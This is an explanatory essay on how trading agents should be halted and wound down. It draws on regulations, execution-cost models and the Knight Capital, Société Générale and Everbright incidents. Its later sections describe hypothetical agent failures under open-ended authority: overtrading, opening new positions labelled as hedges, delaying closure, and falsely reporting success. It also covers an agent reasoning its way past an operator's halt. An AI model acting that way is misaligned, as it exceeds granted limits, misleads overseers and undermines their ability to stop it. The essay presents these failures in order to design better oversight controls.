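| State | What the agent may do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Trade within its normal limits | An orderly halt moves it to Checking |
| Checking | Cancel orders that add risk and compare its records with the broker's | If the records match, it moves to Winding down; if they still differ after a set time, to Frozen |
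| Winding down | Take listed actions that pass the portfolio-level test | If it reaches the end state, it moves to Stopped; if it reaches the deadline or another limit first, to Frozen |
| Frozen | Nothing, while a person takes over | The person settles the positions and moves it to Stopped, or approves a new plan and returns it to Checking |
| Stopped | Nothing | A named person may restart it |

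The operator can order an immediate halt at any point, which moves the agent straight to the Frozen state. A separate program then cancels any unfinished wind-down orders and leaves the protective stops in place, because a fault in the agent could prevent it from doing this itself.

In the bank trade, the agent enters Checking at 10:14 with 400 Southern shares sold. Suppose the broker's records show that another 250 have just filled. The agent corrects its figure to 650 and may now sell only 350 more. If it sells 200 of those before the price falls below $49.80, it has sold 850 in total. After six minutes it cancels the rest of the order and sells 150 Northern shares. It then has 850 shares on each side and moves to Stopped.

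The agent can't return itself to Running, even if the problem seems to have gone away. Otherwise it could start a new trade during the wind-down and then need another wind-down to finish it. An agent with a more serious fault might use its permission to trade for purposes the operator never intended, so a separate program has to enforce the limits.

### What the trading rules require

The European Commission's RTS 6 provides for an orderly withdrawal from the market but does not list its steps. It does require most of the information that a wind-down plan would need. Under Article 16(5), the firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible. Article 17(1) lists an orderly withdrawal alongside adjusting an algorithm and shutting it down, so the regulation treats it as distinct from the shutdown without disorder that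 Article 14(3) requires.

Article 17 also requires the firm to assess its effective exposure continuously and to be able to calculate it in real time. For derivatives, its controls must cover the positions of whole strategies. A firm that meets these requirements should already have much of the data for a portfolio-level test, although the regulation doesn't require it to run one before each wind-down trade.

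A firm's ordinary limits may block the order that would complete a hedge. Article 15(6) allows the firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. The risk management function must verify each exception, and a designated person must authorise it. This procedure guards against careless exceptions but may be too slow for a hedge missing a leg in a fast market. Having the same people approve a wind-down plan in advance would avoid some of the delay.

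The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2018), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, is more specific about planning. SS5/18, its statement on algorithmic trading, expects a firm to decide in advance what will happen to outstanding orders when it uses a kill switch. The written procedure must also set out the factors to consider in stopping and restarting, and identify who has authority to restart, which must require manual intervention.

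SS5/18 covers the risk that positions create, but it doesn't list actions for them. The firm's risk managers should consider what would happen if a malfunction caused trading to stop or to continue out of control. The Prudential Regulation Authority's two examples of the resulting risks are exposures that grow beyond their limits and obligations that the firm fails to meet. These correspond to the drifting hedge and the missed deadline. The risk managers should prepare and carry out a plan to mitigate each risk, and an orderly halt could be part of that plan.

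FIA's 2024 guidance says a kill switch may accept orders that reduce risk while blocking those that increase it, but doesn't say how to distinguish them. An exchange that sees only one leg of a trade will probably have to use some form of reduce-only rule, while a firm that sees both legs can test whether an order reduces the portfolio's risk.

### Risk reduction mode in India

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) has run a system that combines the two approaches since December 2018, according to a circular from NSE Clearing (2018). The exchange restricts a member firm once margin requirements use up 90% of the firm's capital or trading limit. According to NSE's *Risk Reduction Mode*, the exchange then cancels all the firm's unexecuted orders and accepts new ones that reduce open positions. It also accepts orders that increase positions if the firm has enough margin, so a firm with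 some capital left may still be able to complete a hedge.

Every new order must be immediate-or-cancel, meaning that the exchange cancels any part that doesn't fill at once. This keeps new resting orders from building up, but the firm also can't replace a protective stop that the exchange has just cancelled. Normal trading resumes when margin use falls below 85%. The gap between the two thresholds prevents a firm near 90% from switching in and out of the mode with every small price change.

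The mode has a trigger, a list of permitted actions and an end state, but NSE gives no deadline. The end state is defined by a level of margin use, so a firm could reach it while one leg of a trade is still unhedged. NSE is stricter with members whose trading access it has withdrawn. They may use a separate facility that accepts only orders reducing their existing positions. Such a member could reduce the larger leg of an incomplete hedge but could not add to the smaller one.

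### Safe states and machine stops

The EU's AI Act has a broader requirement for high-risk AI systems. Once it takes effect, the people overseeing such a system must be able to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Most trading agents will fall outside this rule, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading. The wording is still a useful standard for them, because an agent that halts with only half of a hedge in place does not leave the account in a safe state.

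Industrial engineers have used this distinction for decades. The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is controlled but leaves the power on, according to *stop and emergency stop function* from Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives.

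For a trading agent, category 0 corresponds to an immediate halt, and category 1 to an orderly halt that ends by withdrawing permission to trade. Category 2 would suit an options book that nobody can close today. The agent would stop taking new business but could keep adjusting the hedge. The operator would need to keep watching it because it could still make mistakes in the orders it sends.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to end a dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, the stop must trigger or allow certain protective movements. A machine must not drop what it is holding when it stops. Machines do not need an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine, for much the same reason that a trading agent should not leave the Stopped state by itself.

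The European Union gives the remote supervisor of a self-driving machine, such as a warehouse vehicle, an even shorter list of permitted actions: start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera. A trading operator similarly needs to see the account's positions and prices before approving a wind-down.

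The comparison is limited because a portfolio can become less safe after the stop, unlike a robot arm with its brakes on. Engineers can also test the arm's stop many times under the same conditions, which a trading operator can't do in a live market.

### MakerDAO's shutdown contract

Some crypto systems put the whole wind-down into software. MakerDAO, now called Sky, issued a token called dai that was meant to stay worth $1. Users created dai by borrowing it against crypto such as ether, which they locked in accounts called vaults. MakerDAO's *End* describes a contract, a program on the blockchain, that could close the whole system. It worked roughly as follows:

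1. It stopped new deposits and borrowing, and blocked changes to the rules that could interfere with the shutdown.
2. It fixed a final price for each type of collateral, using the system's price feed.
3. It cancelled each vault's debt and took collateral of the same value.
4. Vault owners could withdraw any collateral that was left.
5. After a waiting period, the contract fixed the total amount of dai and calculated how much of each type of collateral one dai could claim.
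6. Holders exchanged their dai for that collateral.

Suppose the final price of ether is $2,000. One vault holds 1 ether and owes 1,200 dai, and another holds 1 ether and owes 2,200 dai. The contract takes 0.6 ether from the first vault and leaves its owner 0.4. It takes all the ether in the second, which is worth $200 less than the debt. Holders of the 3,400 dai share 1.6 ether, worth $3,200, so each dai is worth about 94 cents. The contract doesn't use the first owner's 0.4 ether to cover the $200 shortfall, because its designers chose to protect vault owners ahead of dai holders.

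This design settles in advance who bears a shortfall, which a trading plan should also do if several clients share an account. Unlike a trading agent, the system can shut down without finding buyers for everything, because most of the steps only divide up collateral it already holds.

The contract closes the system's own positions by transferring their risk to the token's holders. They owned a token worth about $1 and now own ether, whose price can fall the next day. MakerDAO warned that many of them might sell at once and push prices down.

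The waiting period shows how hard it is to set a time limit. It gives people time to settle vaults and finish auctions of seized collateral. If it is too short, the contract may miscalculate the total debt. If it is far too long, the shutdown may never reach the later steps. The first step freezes the settings, which keeps an attacker from changing the plan during the shutdown but also prevents anyone from correcting the waiting period.

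A wrong price is an even greater problem. If hackers have manipulated the price feed, the contract may lock in the false price and give some users too much collateral. MakerDAO concluded that shutdown was not a workable response to an attack on the price feed. A trading agent that halts because its prices look wrong faces a similar problem, and should hold its positions until it has another source of prices.

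Holders of MakerDAO's voting token, MKR, could start the shutdown by voting or by depositing 50,000 MKR, according to MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)*. Depositors lost their tokens whether or not the shutdown went ahead, which discouraged frivolous attempts. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* now lists the deposit method as deprecated, so the design is mainly useful as a detailed example.

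### Winding down a bank's trading book

Banks' wind-down plans cover far more complicated positions and leave more decisions to people. In *SS1/22* (2022), in effect since March 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects large UK banks with major trading businesses to be able to close those businesses in an orderly way, meaning through a timely and measured process that avoids disrupting the UK financial system. A wind-down can meet that standard and still be expensive for the bank.

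The bank first divides its portfolio into segments and gives each one an exit strategy. It can end positions early, let contracts run until they expire, transfer them to another firm, hedge them, or take steps to preserve its cash. These suggested actions are close to those for an agent. The active wind-down comes first and lasts until the bank has exited every position it can without excessive cost. During the passive wind-down that follows, the bank hedges the remaining positions, known as the rump, as far as possible until the contracts expire.

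In *Solvent wind-down of trading books* (2025), the EU's Single Resolution Board, which plans for the failure of large banks in the euro area, asks banks to assume the opposite order. A bank should normally plan for six months in which it cannot end trades on its own initiative, so its positions shrink only as contracts expire or clients choose to leave. It can then close positions actively until the end of the second year. The assumption is cautious, because other firms may not want to make new private contracts with a bank that has just failed. For the same reason, the bank should prioritize hedging with exchange-listed products from the first day. An agent's plan could likewise name a hedge that will probably still be available if its usual trading partners withdraw.

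The Single Resolution Board also divides the rump into positions that would cost the bank more to sell than to keep, and positions that it couldn't sell at all. This division would also help an agent's operator, who can reconsider selling the first kind if prices improve but has to arrange a hedge or a long-term owner for the second.

Both regulators warn against treating each part of the book separately. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to count the cost of replacement hedges when they dispose of a risk and its hedge at different times. If one buyer takes both, the bank avoids that cost. The Single Resolution Board asks for a clear sequence that accounts for how the parts depend on each other.

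The Prudential Regulation Authority also says a warning indicator should not automatically trigger a fixed set of actions. It may lead to a meeting of senior managers, who use up-to-date information to decide what to do. A bank has time for this, since it can take days to update its figures and months to close its positions. The operator of the bank trade has only minutes, so an agent's plan has to specify more of the actions in advance. The regulator's concern still applies to events the plan doesn't cover, such as a takeover bid for Southern during the wind-down. In that case, the agent should stop selling Southern and call the operator.

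## How fast to stop

The wind-down plan for the bank trade gave the agent six minutes to sell the last Southern shares and 15 minutes to finish everything. An operator setting such a deadline has to balance the higher cost of selling fast against the market risk of selling slowly. A longer deadline also gives a faulty agent more time to do damage, so the operator may decide that the agent shouldn't trade at all after the halt.

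### The Almgren–Chriss model

A large sale lowers the price the seller receives because the first shares go to the buyers offering the most and the rest go to buyers offering less. Economists call this drop temporary impact because new buyers usually arrive and the price recovers if the seller pauses. Other traders may also take heavy selling as a sign that the shares are worth less, which causes a lasting drop called permanent impact.

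Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, put the choice of speed into a model. In its simplest case, a seller gets rid of a position worth *X* dollars at a constant rate over *T* days. Temporary impact is linear, meaning that selling twice as fast pushes the price down twice as far. The price drop is then proportional to the rate of selling, *X*/*T*, and the seller suffers it on all *X* dollars, so the expected cost is

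ηX²/T

where η measures how strongly the price reacts to selling. The model also includes permanent impact and fixed costs such as fees, but at a constant rate these come to nearly the same total whether the sale is fast or slow.

While the sale is going on, the price also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with the seller. This gives the seller's result a standard deviation of

σX√(T/3)

where σ is the daily volatility. If the seller kept the whole position for *T* days, the standard deviation would be σX√T. The 3 appears because the position shrinks steadily to zero, and the average of its squared size during the sale is a third of what it was at the start.

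Suppose an agent stops with an unhedged $10 million position whose daily volatility is 2%, and that selling it over a full trading day of six and a half hours costs 5 basis points (0.05%).

| Length of the sale | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Loss exceeded one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $5,000 | $115,000 | $195,000 |
| 55 minutes | $36,000 | $43,000 | $107,000 |
| A tenth of a day (39 minutes) | $50,000 | $37,000 | $110,000 |
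| Five minutes | $390,000 | $13,000 | $412,000 |

The last column adds 1.645 standard deviations to the expected cost, which gives the loss that would be exceeded one time in 20 under a normal distribution. Almgren and Chriss suggest this kind of measure for sellers who want to combine cost and risk in a single number. Here the measure is lowest for a sale lasting about 55 minutes. A five-minute sale removes nearly all the market risk, but its expected cost is almost twice the standard deviation from holding the whole position for a day.

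Selling at a constant rate is never quite the best choice for someone who dislikes risk. Suppose the agent takes the full day but sells two thirds of the position in the first half and the rest in the second. The expected cost rises by only about $560, while its standard deviation falls from $115,000 to $102,000. Almgren and Chriss show that a small shift toward earlier selling always has this advantage, because the reduction in risk is proportional to the size of the shift, while the extra cost is proportional to its square.

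Their best schedule sells quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Its natural time scale, which they call the half-life although it is the time in which the position falls to about 37% of its original size, is

√(η/λ) / σ

where λ is the extra expected cost, in dollars, that the seller will accept to reduce the variance by one squared dollar. With λ at one millionth, a value they use in an example, the half-life of the $10 million position is about 2.3 hours.

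The half-life doesn't depend on the deadline. Given two days, the agent would still sell about 94% of the position on the first day. The second day would save little money, but the agent would keep its permission to trade for twice as long. An operator can therefore set a fairly tight deadline without making the sale much more expensive.

### Where linear impact misleads

Operators often halt agents when markets are disturbed, and the disturbance changes the model's inputs. If volatility doubled to 4%, the sale length that minimizes the one-in-20 loss would fall from 55 minutes to about 35. If the impact cost also rose fivefold because buyers had withdrawn, the best length would rise to about 100 minutes. A plan with a fixed deadline should therefore allow for both changes. Almgren and Chriss suggest raising the volatility estimate to allow for surprises, but doing only that would make the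 agent sell faster just when selling fast had become expensive.

The linear cost is also doubtful. Almgren and Chriss themselves think the cost may rise faster than the model predicts for large positions. Their formula for the half-life doesn't contain *X*, so a $10 million position and a $1 billion position in the same share would get the same schedule. They recommend using different values of η for positions of different sizes.

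Other evidence suggests that a fast sale may cost much less. The lecture slides *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms* summarise research in which the price change from a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size. If impact also grew with the square root of the selling rate, the five-minute sale would cost about $44,000 instead of $390,000. Both figures assume that a sale spread over a full day costs 5 basis points, so an operator who has measured costs only on slow sales can't tell which is closer.

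Very fast sales can also cost much more than a formula based on ordinary sales predicts. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) examined a sale of 75,000 stock index futures during the "flash crash" of May 2010. An algorithm completed the sale in about 20 minutes, although similar orders in earlier months had taken five or six hours. Their formula, which has no term for speed, predicted that the price would fall by about 0.6%, but it fell by 5.1% and soon recovered. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the speed may explain much of the difference, though markets were already nervous that day. Selling would also cost more if other agents were selling the same thing at the same time.

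### Closing hedged positions in the right order

When a position has several parts, selling each part as fast as possible may increase the risk, because the easiest part to sell is often the hedge for another part. Clearing houses face this problem when they have to close a defaulting member's positions. *Close-Out Risk Evaluation (CORE)*, by Avellaneda and Cont, gives a method for choosing the order of the sales.

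Avellaneda and Cont give the example of a defaulted clearing house member that owns 10 million shares of a Brazilian ETF and has a private contract to deliver the same number in a year. The two positions offset each other, but the clearing house can sell the ETF in one day and can't auction the contract until day 15. Avellaneda and Cont assume that a bad price move costs 100 million reais on either position.

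If the clearing house sells the ETF on day 1, it may sell just after the price has fallen. The private contract is then unhedged for two weeks, and it loses money if the price climbs back above its starting level. In the worst case the clearing house loses 100 million reais on each position, so it needs 200 million in reserve. If it keeps both until day 15 and closes them together, it needs no reserve, as long as the two prices move exactly together.

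The choice is harder if the market can absorb only 5 million ETF shares a day, because the clearing house must then sell half the shares before the auction. Selling that half on day 1 could require 100 million reais from day 2 until the auction. Selling it on day 14 could require 50 million that day and 100 million on day 15. Both schedules have the same worst case, but the later sale exposes the clearing house to it for only one day. The later sale is also better if the auction takes place early.

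The general method works like this:

1. For each instrument, set the most that the clearing house can sell in a day without moving the price.
2. Choose a set of extreme price changes for each day, with wider ranges for later days.
3. For any proposed schedule, calculate the worst total loss on each day, counting both completed sales and positions still open.
4. Choose the schedule with the smallest sum of these daily losses.

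Adding up the days penalises a schedule more for carrying a large risk for two weeks than for carrying it for an afternoon. The calculation is a linear program, which software can solve quickly even for large portfolios.

Avellaneda and Cont tested the method on seven hypothetical portfolios, each of which included options that could be closed only on day 15. The method reduced the worst-case loss by between 16% and 68% compared with selling everything as soon as possible. One portfolio held 2,000 futures on the dollar as a hedge for such options, and the clearing house could sell 500 a day. Selling as soon as possible used up the hedge in four days. The method sold 58 futures early and kept the rest until the last four days, which reduced the worst-case loss by about a fifth.

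The Brazilian exchange B3 uses CORE to set the collateral that its members must provide. The test results depend on portfolios that the exchange's own researchers suggested and on the assumed daily limits. In CORE, a sale within the limit does not affect the price and a sale above it is impossible, whereas in the Almgren–Chriss model every sale has some cost.

A trading agent can use the same idea on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent has to close a $10 million long position in stock A, hedged by a $10 million short position in stock B, and the market can absorb $2 million of A an hour but $10 million of B. The agent should buy back B at only $2 million an hour, so that the hedge shrinks at the same pace as the position it protects. This takes five hours, which is a long time to leave a suspect agent trading.

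### Allowing for a faulty wind-down

Both methods assume that the seller follows the schedule. An agent that has just malfunctioned may not, because the fault could also affect the wind-down. For example, if the agent has been misreading its positions, it may sell shares it doesn't own.

Let *C*ₒ be the cost of an orderly halt that works properly, and *C*f the cost of freezing the account until a person takes over. Both include a charge for market risk. Let *p* be the probability that the fault reaches the wind-down, *r* the damage it would then do per minute, and *t* the length of the wind-down in minutes. If the fault doesn't reach the wind-down, the orderly halt costs *C*ₒ. If it does, and nobody notices until the end, it costs *C*ₒ + *rt*. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected cost of *C*ₒ + *prt*, so the operator should choose the orderly halt when

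Cₒ + prt < Cf

For the $10 million position, *C*ₒ is $107,000 if the operator uses the one-in-20 loss as the charge for risk and the sale takes 55 minutes. If a person instead takes over two hours after a freeze and sells the position in the same way, the longer wait raises the one-in-20 loss to about $231,000. The orderly halt is therefore better if *prt* is below $124,000.

| Damage per minute (r) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
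|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $550: wind down | $5,500: wind down | $27,500: wind down |
| $20,000 | $11,000: wind down | $110,000: wind down | $550,000: freeze |
| $1 million | $550,000: freeze | $5.5 million: freeze | $27.5 million: freeze |

The two halts break even when *p* times *r* is about $2,250 a minute. An operator without a good estimate of *p* can often still decide, because *r* varies much more. An agent that can send only a few small orders an hour might do $100 of damage a minute, and the orderly halt would then be worthwhile even if the fault were certain to reach it. At $1 million a minute, the orderly halt would be worthwhile only if *p* were below about 0.2%.

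The operator can also change *t*. With *p* at 10% and *r* at $20,000, the 55-minute wind-down costs $217,000 in total, only slightly less than freezing. Shortening it to 26 minutes lowers the total to about $176,000. The faster sale moves the price more, but a faulty agent would have about half as long to do damage. If someone is watching and can freeze the agent two minutes after it goes wrong, the expected damage falls further, to *p* times *r* times two.

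These results depend on how much the operator dislikes risk. In this example, waiting adds risk but no expected cost, so an operator who cared only about the average result would always freeze. That would change if freezing had a cost, such as the loss from letting an option lapse unused.

The reason for the halt is usually evidence about *p*. If an exchange's cooling system has failed, the agent is probably working properly, and the operator can let it wind down its positions on other venues. If the agent has sent orders that nobody can explain, *p* may be close to 1. The operator can decide in advance which triggers call for an immediate halt and which for an orderly one, and default to an immediate halt when the cause is unknown.

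### Knight Capital, August 2012

When a fault does damage quickly, even a short delay in stopping it is expensive. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on August 1, 2012. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013) and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

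The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the setting that should have switched on a new feature switched on an old one, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old feature was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's purchase or sale was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, and nobody had tested the old feature since. So the server kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades.

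The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. This is a rough figure, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. At that rate, five minutes spent looking for the cause with the router still connected cost about $50 million.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still connected, and one of their repairs made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so orders reaching those servers switched on the old feature too. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

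When the router finally stopped, Knight was long about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The two sides were nearly equal in size but did not properly hedge each other because they were in different companies. Suppose the positions within each side were equal in size, each stock had a daily volatility of 2% from its own news, and the market as a whole had a daily volatility of 1%. If the account had been frozen for a day, its profit or loss would then have had a standard deviation of about $11 million, roughly what the fault cost in one minute. The real figure was probably higher, since some positions must have been larger than others, but even three times that amount would equal only three more minutes of the fault.

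Freezing for a day would have cost about $19 million by the one-in-20 measure. Even a ten-minute wind-down that cost nothing in itself would have been worth trying only if *p* was below about one in five. Knight's staff didn't know what was wrong with the router, so they had no grounds for estimating *p* that low if the wind-down orders had to pass through it.

Once the router was off, Knight could consider selling its positions more slowly through a different system. Selling quickly would have been expensive. In 37 of the stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading, and reversing those trades at the same speed could have moved prices about as far the other way. It was probably best to halt the router immediately and then sell in an orderly way through other systems. The SEC's figure for the loss doesn't separate the damage done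 before the stop from the cost of the sale afterwards.

### What past failures suggest about p

Repairs have caused runaway trading at other firms too. Clark's *How to keep markets safe in the era of high-speed trading* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, October 2012) reports on interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearing houses. Two of the four clearing brokers, two thirds of the firms trading with their own money and every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one runaway algorithm.

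One firm had two incidents. After the first, it added more checks on its orders. The second came from a bug that someone introduced while fixing the code that caused the first. A few firms also told the researchers that they created new strategies by altering old code and started using them within minutes.

The survey shows that runaway algorithms were common, but not how likely a fault is to reach the wind-down. It doesn't report how many repairs worked, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also covers only a few firms, long before agents built on language models were available. Still, the survey and Knight's failed repair are enough to rule out treating *p* as zero.

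A wind-down plan written in advance should be safer than a repair improvised while orders are still going out. But the agent rarely runs its wind-down code, so a change elsewhere in the system can break it without anyone noticing, as happened with the old feature on Knight's servers. Recovery procedures can also cause faults. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery system, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC.

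Practice runs give an operator limited evidence about *p*. If the wind-down has a 10% chance of failing each time, 30 runs in a row will still succeed about 4% of the time. An operator needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1%. Even then, the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests. An agent that winds down correctly in normal operation may fail when its position records are wrong, so some tests should include wrong records, missing prices and rejected orders.

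The operator can also reduce *p* by having a separate program carry out the wind-down as well as enforce its limits. If a language model misread its instructions while trading, it may misread them again while closing the positions. A simple program that follows a fixed list of wind-down actions won't make the same mistake, although it still needs accurate position records. In Flanagan (2012), *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight*, Michael Chin of Mantara, which sold a hardware kill switch, argues for a similar separation between a trading system and the program that monitors it.

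### Société Générale, January 2008

The French bank Société Générale had a very large position to sell but little reason to distrust the people selling it. One of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bought about €50 billion of European stock index futures and entered fake trades to make them look hedged. The bank worked out the full size of the position on Sunday, January 20, 2008. It started selling on Monday, finished on Wednesday evening and announced the fraud on Thursday.

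The bank limited how fast it closed the position by staying below 10% of trading in each contract. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) reports that its share reached 8.1% in the main European contract on Monday and fell to 5.9% by Wednesday. The bank's internal inspectors put the loss on the position at €6.4 billion. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), Kerviel had also hidden a €1.5 billion profit from 2007, which reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

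Société Générale's *10 Points to Better Understand the Jérôme Kerviel Affair* (2016) says the bank had no choice but to sell quickly and in secret. The position was one and a half times the bank's capital (which implies capital of about €33 billion), and the bank feared it would collapse.

The Almgren–Chriss formula only partly supports this argument. With a daily volatility of 1.1%, the average for the previous month, the proceeds from selling €50 billion at a constant rate over three days have a standard deviation of €550 million. Over 12 days it would be €1.1 billion, or about 3% of the bank's capital, and a bank can survive a loss of that size. But volatility that week was far above the monthly average, and the formula leaves out the danger that other banks would stop lending to Société Générale if they learned of the position.

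The bank and outside economists disagree about how much the bank's own selling added to the loss. The bank blamed the market. European shares had fallen sharply on Friday afternoon, and Hong Kong's main index dropped 5.4% before trading opened in Europe on Monday. The bank thought its sales were too small a share of trading to matter much.

Kyle and Obizhaeva think the bank's sales were large enough to explain the fall in prices. Their formula predicts the effect of an order from its size, the usual trading volume and the volatility. The position equalled about 28% of an average day's trading in European shares and index futures combined, and the formula predicts that selling it would lower prices by 10.8%. A broad index of European shares fell by 9.4% between Friday's close and its lowest point on Monday. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that the sale itself cost between €2.7 billion and €3.3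 billion, or about half of the loss on the position. The rest of the loss would then have come mainly from price falls before the sale began.

The close match is less convincing than it looks, because the index reached its low on Monday, the first of the three days. If trading volumes were similar each day, the bank's figures imply that it had sold roughly 40% of the position by the end of Monday, for which the formula predicts a fall of about 4.5%. The formula also comes from orders in individual US shares that averaged about 4% of a day's volume, so applying it to a whole continent's markets stretches it far beyond that data. A more conventional method, which Kyle and Obizhaeva reject, predicts a fall of 0.4% for the entire sale. The bank's selling probably pushed prices down, but the fall in Hong Kong came before it, and news from outside Europe must explain part of the drop.

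The estimate of about €3 billion, if right, is the cost of selling €50 billion of futures at a normal pace, not the extra cost of selling them quickly. The formula has no term for speed, and most of the orders it is based on took a few days to complete, as the bank's sale did. A slower sale could have saved only some of the temporary impact. If half of the €3 billion was temporary and the linear model held, selling over 12 days instead of three would have saved about €1.1 billion and doubled the standard deviation of the cost. If nearly all of it was permanent, a slower sale would have added risk and saved almost nothing.

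According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, the French finance minister told parliament that the bank had carried out the sale in a strictly professional way and that the British and German market authorities had confirmed this. The statement is evidence of how the bank behaved in the market, but it doesn't settle whether three days was the right length for the sale.

The need for secrecy was probably a better reason to sell quickly than ordinary price risk. The French securities regulator had allowed the bank to delay its announcement for three days, and keeping the secret for 12 days would have been much harder. If the news had leaked with half the position still unsold, other traders could have sold first and bought back from the bank at lower prices. The bank was also lucky that the US Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates by three quarters of a percentage point on Tuesday,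 which raised share prices while the bank still had futures to sell.

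## Why wind-down authority needs limits

Société Générale limited the speed of its sale even though it had little reason to distrust the people carrying it out. An operator who has just stopped an agent has more reason to set limits. Telling the agent instead to "close out in an orderly way, using your judgement" can go wrong in several ways, although this instruction covers markets that nobody planned for and a capable language model will often follow it sensibly.

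### How an open-ended instruction fails

In the bank trade, the agent has bought 1,000 Northern shares and sold 400 Southern shares. Suppose the odd entry in the log came from a bug that makes the agent treat a partly filled order as a failed one. When told to close out in an orderly way, it tries to sell the missing 600 Southern shares. After 250 have sold, it cancels the rest, concludes that the order failed and sends another order for 600. After four rounds, it has sold 1,400 Southern shares against the 1,000 Northern shares it bought, although each order looked like the missing leg of the hedge.

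An agent can also open new positions and call them hedges. The account has a net bet of $30,000 on bank shares. Suppose the agent sells short $30,000 of an insurer's shares, which are equally volatile and have a 0.3 correlation with the bank bet. The account's standard deviation rises by 18%. A short of only $9,000 would lower it by about 5%, so the agent could truthfully call that trade a hedge even though it barely reduces risk. Either trade adds a position that someone will have to close.

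The agent may also delay closing its positions because a loss might recover. Suppose the account is down $1,000, and the agent decides to close when it is back to even or when the loss reaches $10,000. If prices are always as likely to rise as to fall, the agent gets back to even nine times in ten. One time in ten, it loses another $9,000, so waiting gains nothing on average. An operator who reviewed five such wind-downs would probably see only successes.

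The agent also decides what "orderly" means. Selling slowly, selling fast and holding everything until the market calms down could all count, so the instruction rules out almost nothing. The agent judges whether it has finished as well, so if it considers 150 unmatched shares close enough, it reports success and leaves the account with a $7,500 bet.

An agent can cause these failures without being malicious. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions to permit more than anyone intended.

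### When the agent judges its own halt

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. It advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, much as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop partway through. The reason given is that an unfinished action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

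This is good advice for the bank trade. Before buying any Northern shares, the agent should check that it can borrow Southern shares to sell and that its prices are current. If it has doubts then, it can stop without loss, but stopping after the first purchase would leave it holding Northern shares without the short sale meant to hedge them.

The advice concerns an agent's own decision to stop, and applying it to a halt that the operator has ordered would be dangerous. An agent could reason that selling the last 600 shares does less harm than stopping, and then reason the same way about the next trade. This reasoning has no support in the constitution, under which Claude should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to pause or stop it. "Finishing the task" is also ambiguous, since it could mean completing the hedge, which takes minutes, or holding both positions until the price gap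 closes, which could take weeks. The operator has to specify which in the wind-down plan.

The same plan should apply when the agent halts itself. If an agent detects that its prices are out of date, its recent decisions may be wrong, and any wind-down it improvised would use the same prices. It can request a halt and leave the wind-down to the plan.

### The Everbright case

People can also make mistakes when they have open-ended permission to hedge. On August 16, 2013, the Chinese broker Everbright Securities was trading the difference in price between an ETF and the 180 Shanghai stocks held by the fund. 欧阳's *光大乌龙指* explains that when the ETF costs more than those stocks, a firm can buy the stocks, exchange them for new ETF units and sell the units at a profit.

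Everbright's trader was allowed to buy up to 80 million yuan of shares that day. The first two baskets of orders, worth at most 3.5 million yuan together, caused no trouble. After the trader sent a third, a fault in the program that generated orders produced 26,082 unintended ones within two seconds. A second program was supposed to check orders against the available funds before sending them to the exchange, but the check didn't work for this kind of order. 张's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case from Northwest Normal University, reproduces this account, which the firm gave two days later. The orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, about 290 times the trader's limit, and 7.27 billion yuan of them filled.

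The main Shanghai share index rose almost 6% in about two minutes. At 11:07 the trader noticed the unusual purchases, cancelled the remaining orders, shut down the program that generated them and began selling stock index futures short. Chinese rules barred the firm from selling the shares on the day it bought them. By the lunch break at 11:30, it had sold 253 futures contracts.

During the break, four senior managers agreed to hedge the rest. That afternoon the firm sold another 6,877 futures contracts, each covering roughly 700,000 yuan of shares. It also converted some of the shares it had bought by mistake into ETF units, which it could sell the same day, and sold 1.85 billion yuan of them, according to a regulator's statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Together, the futures and ETF sales offset about nine tenths of the mistaken purchases.

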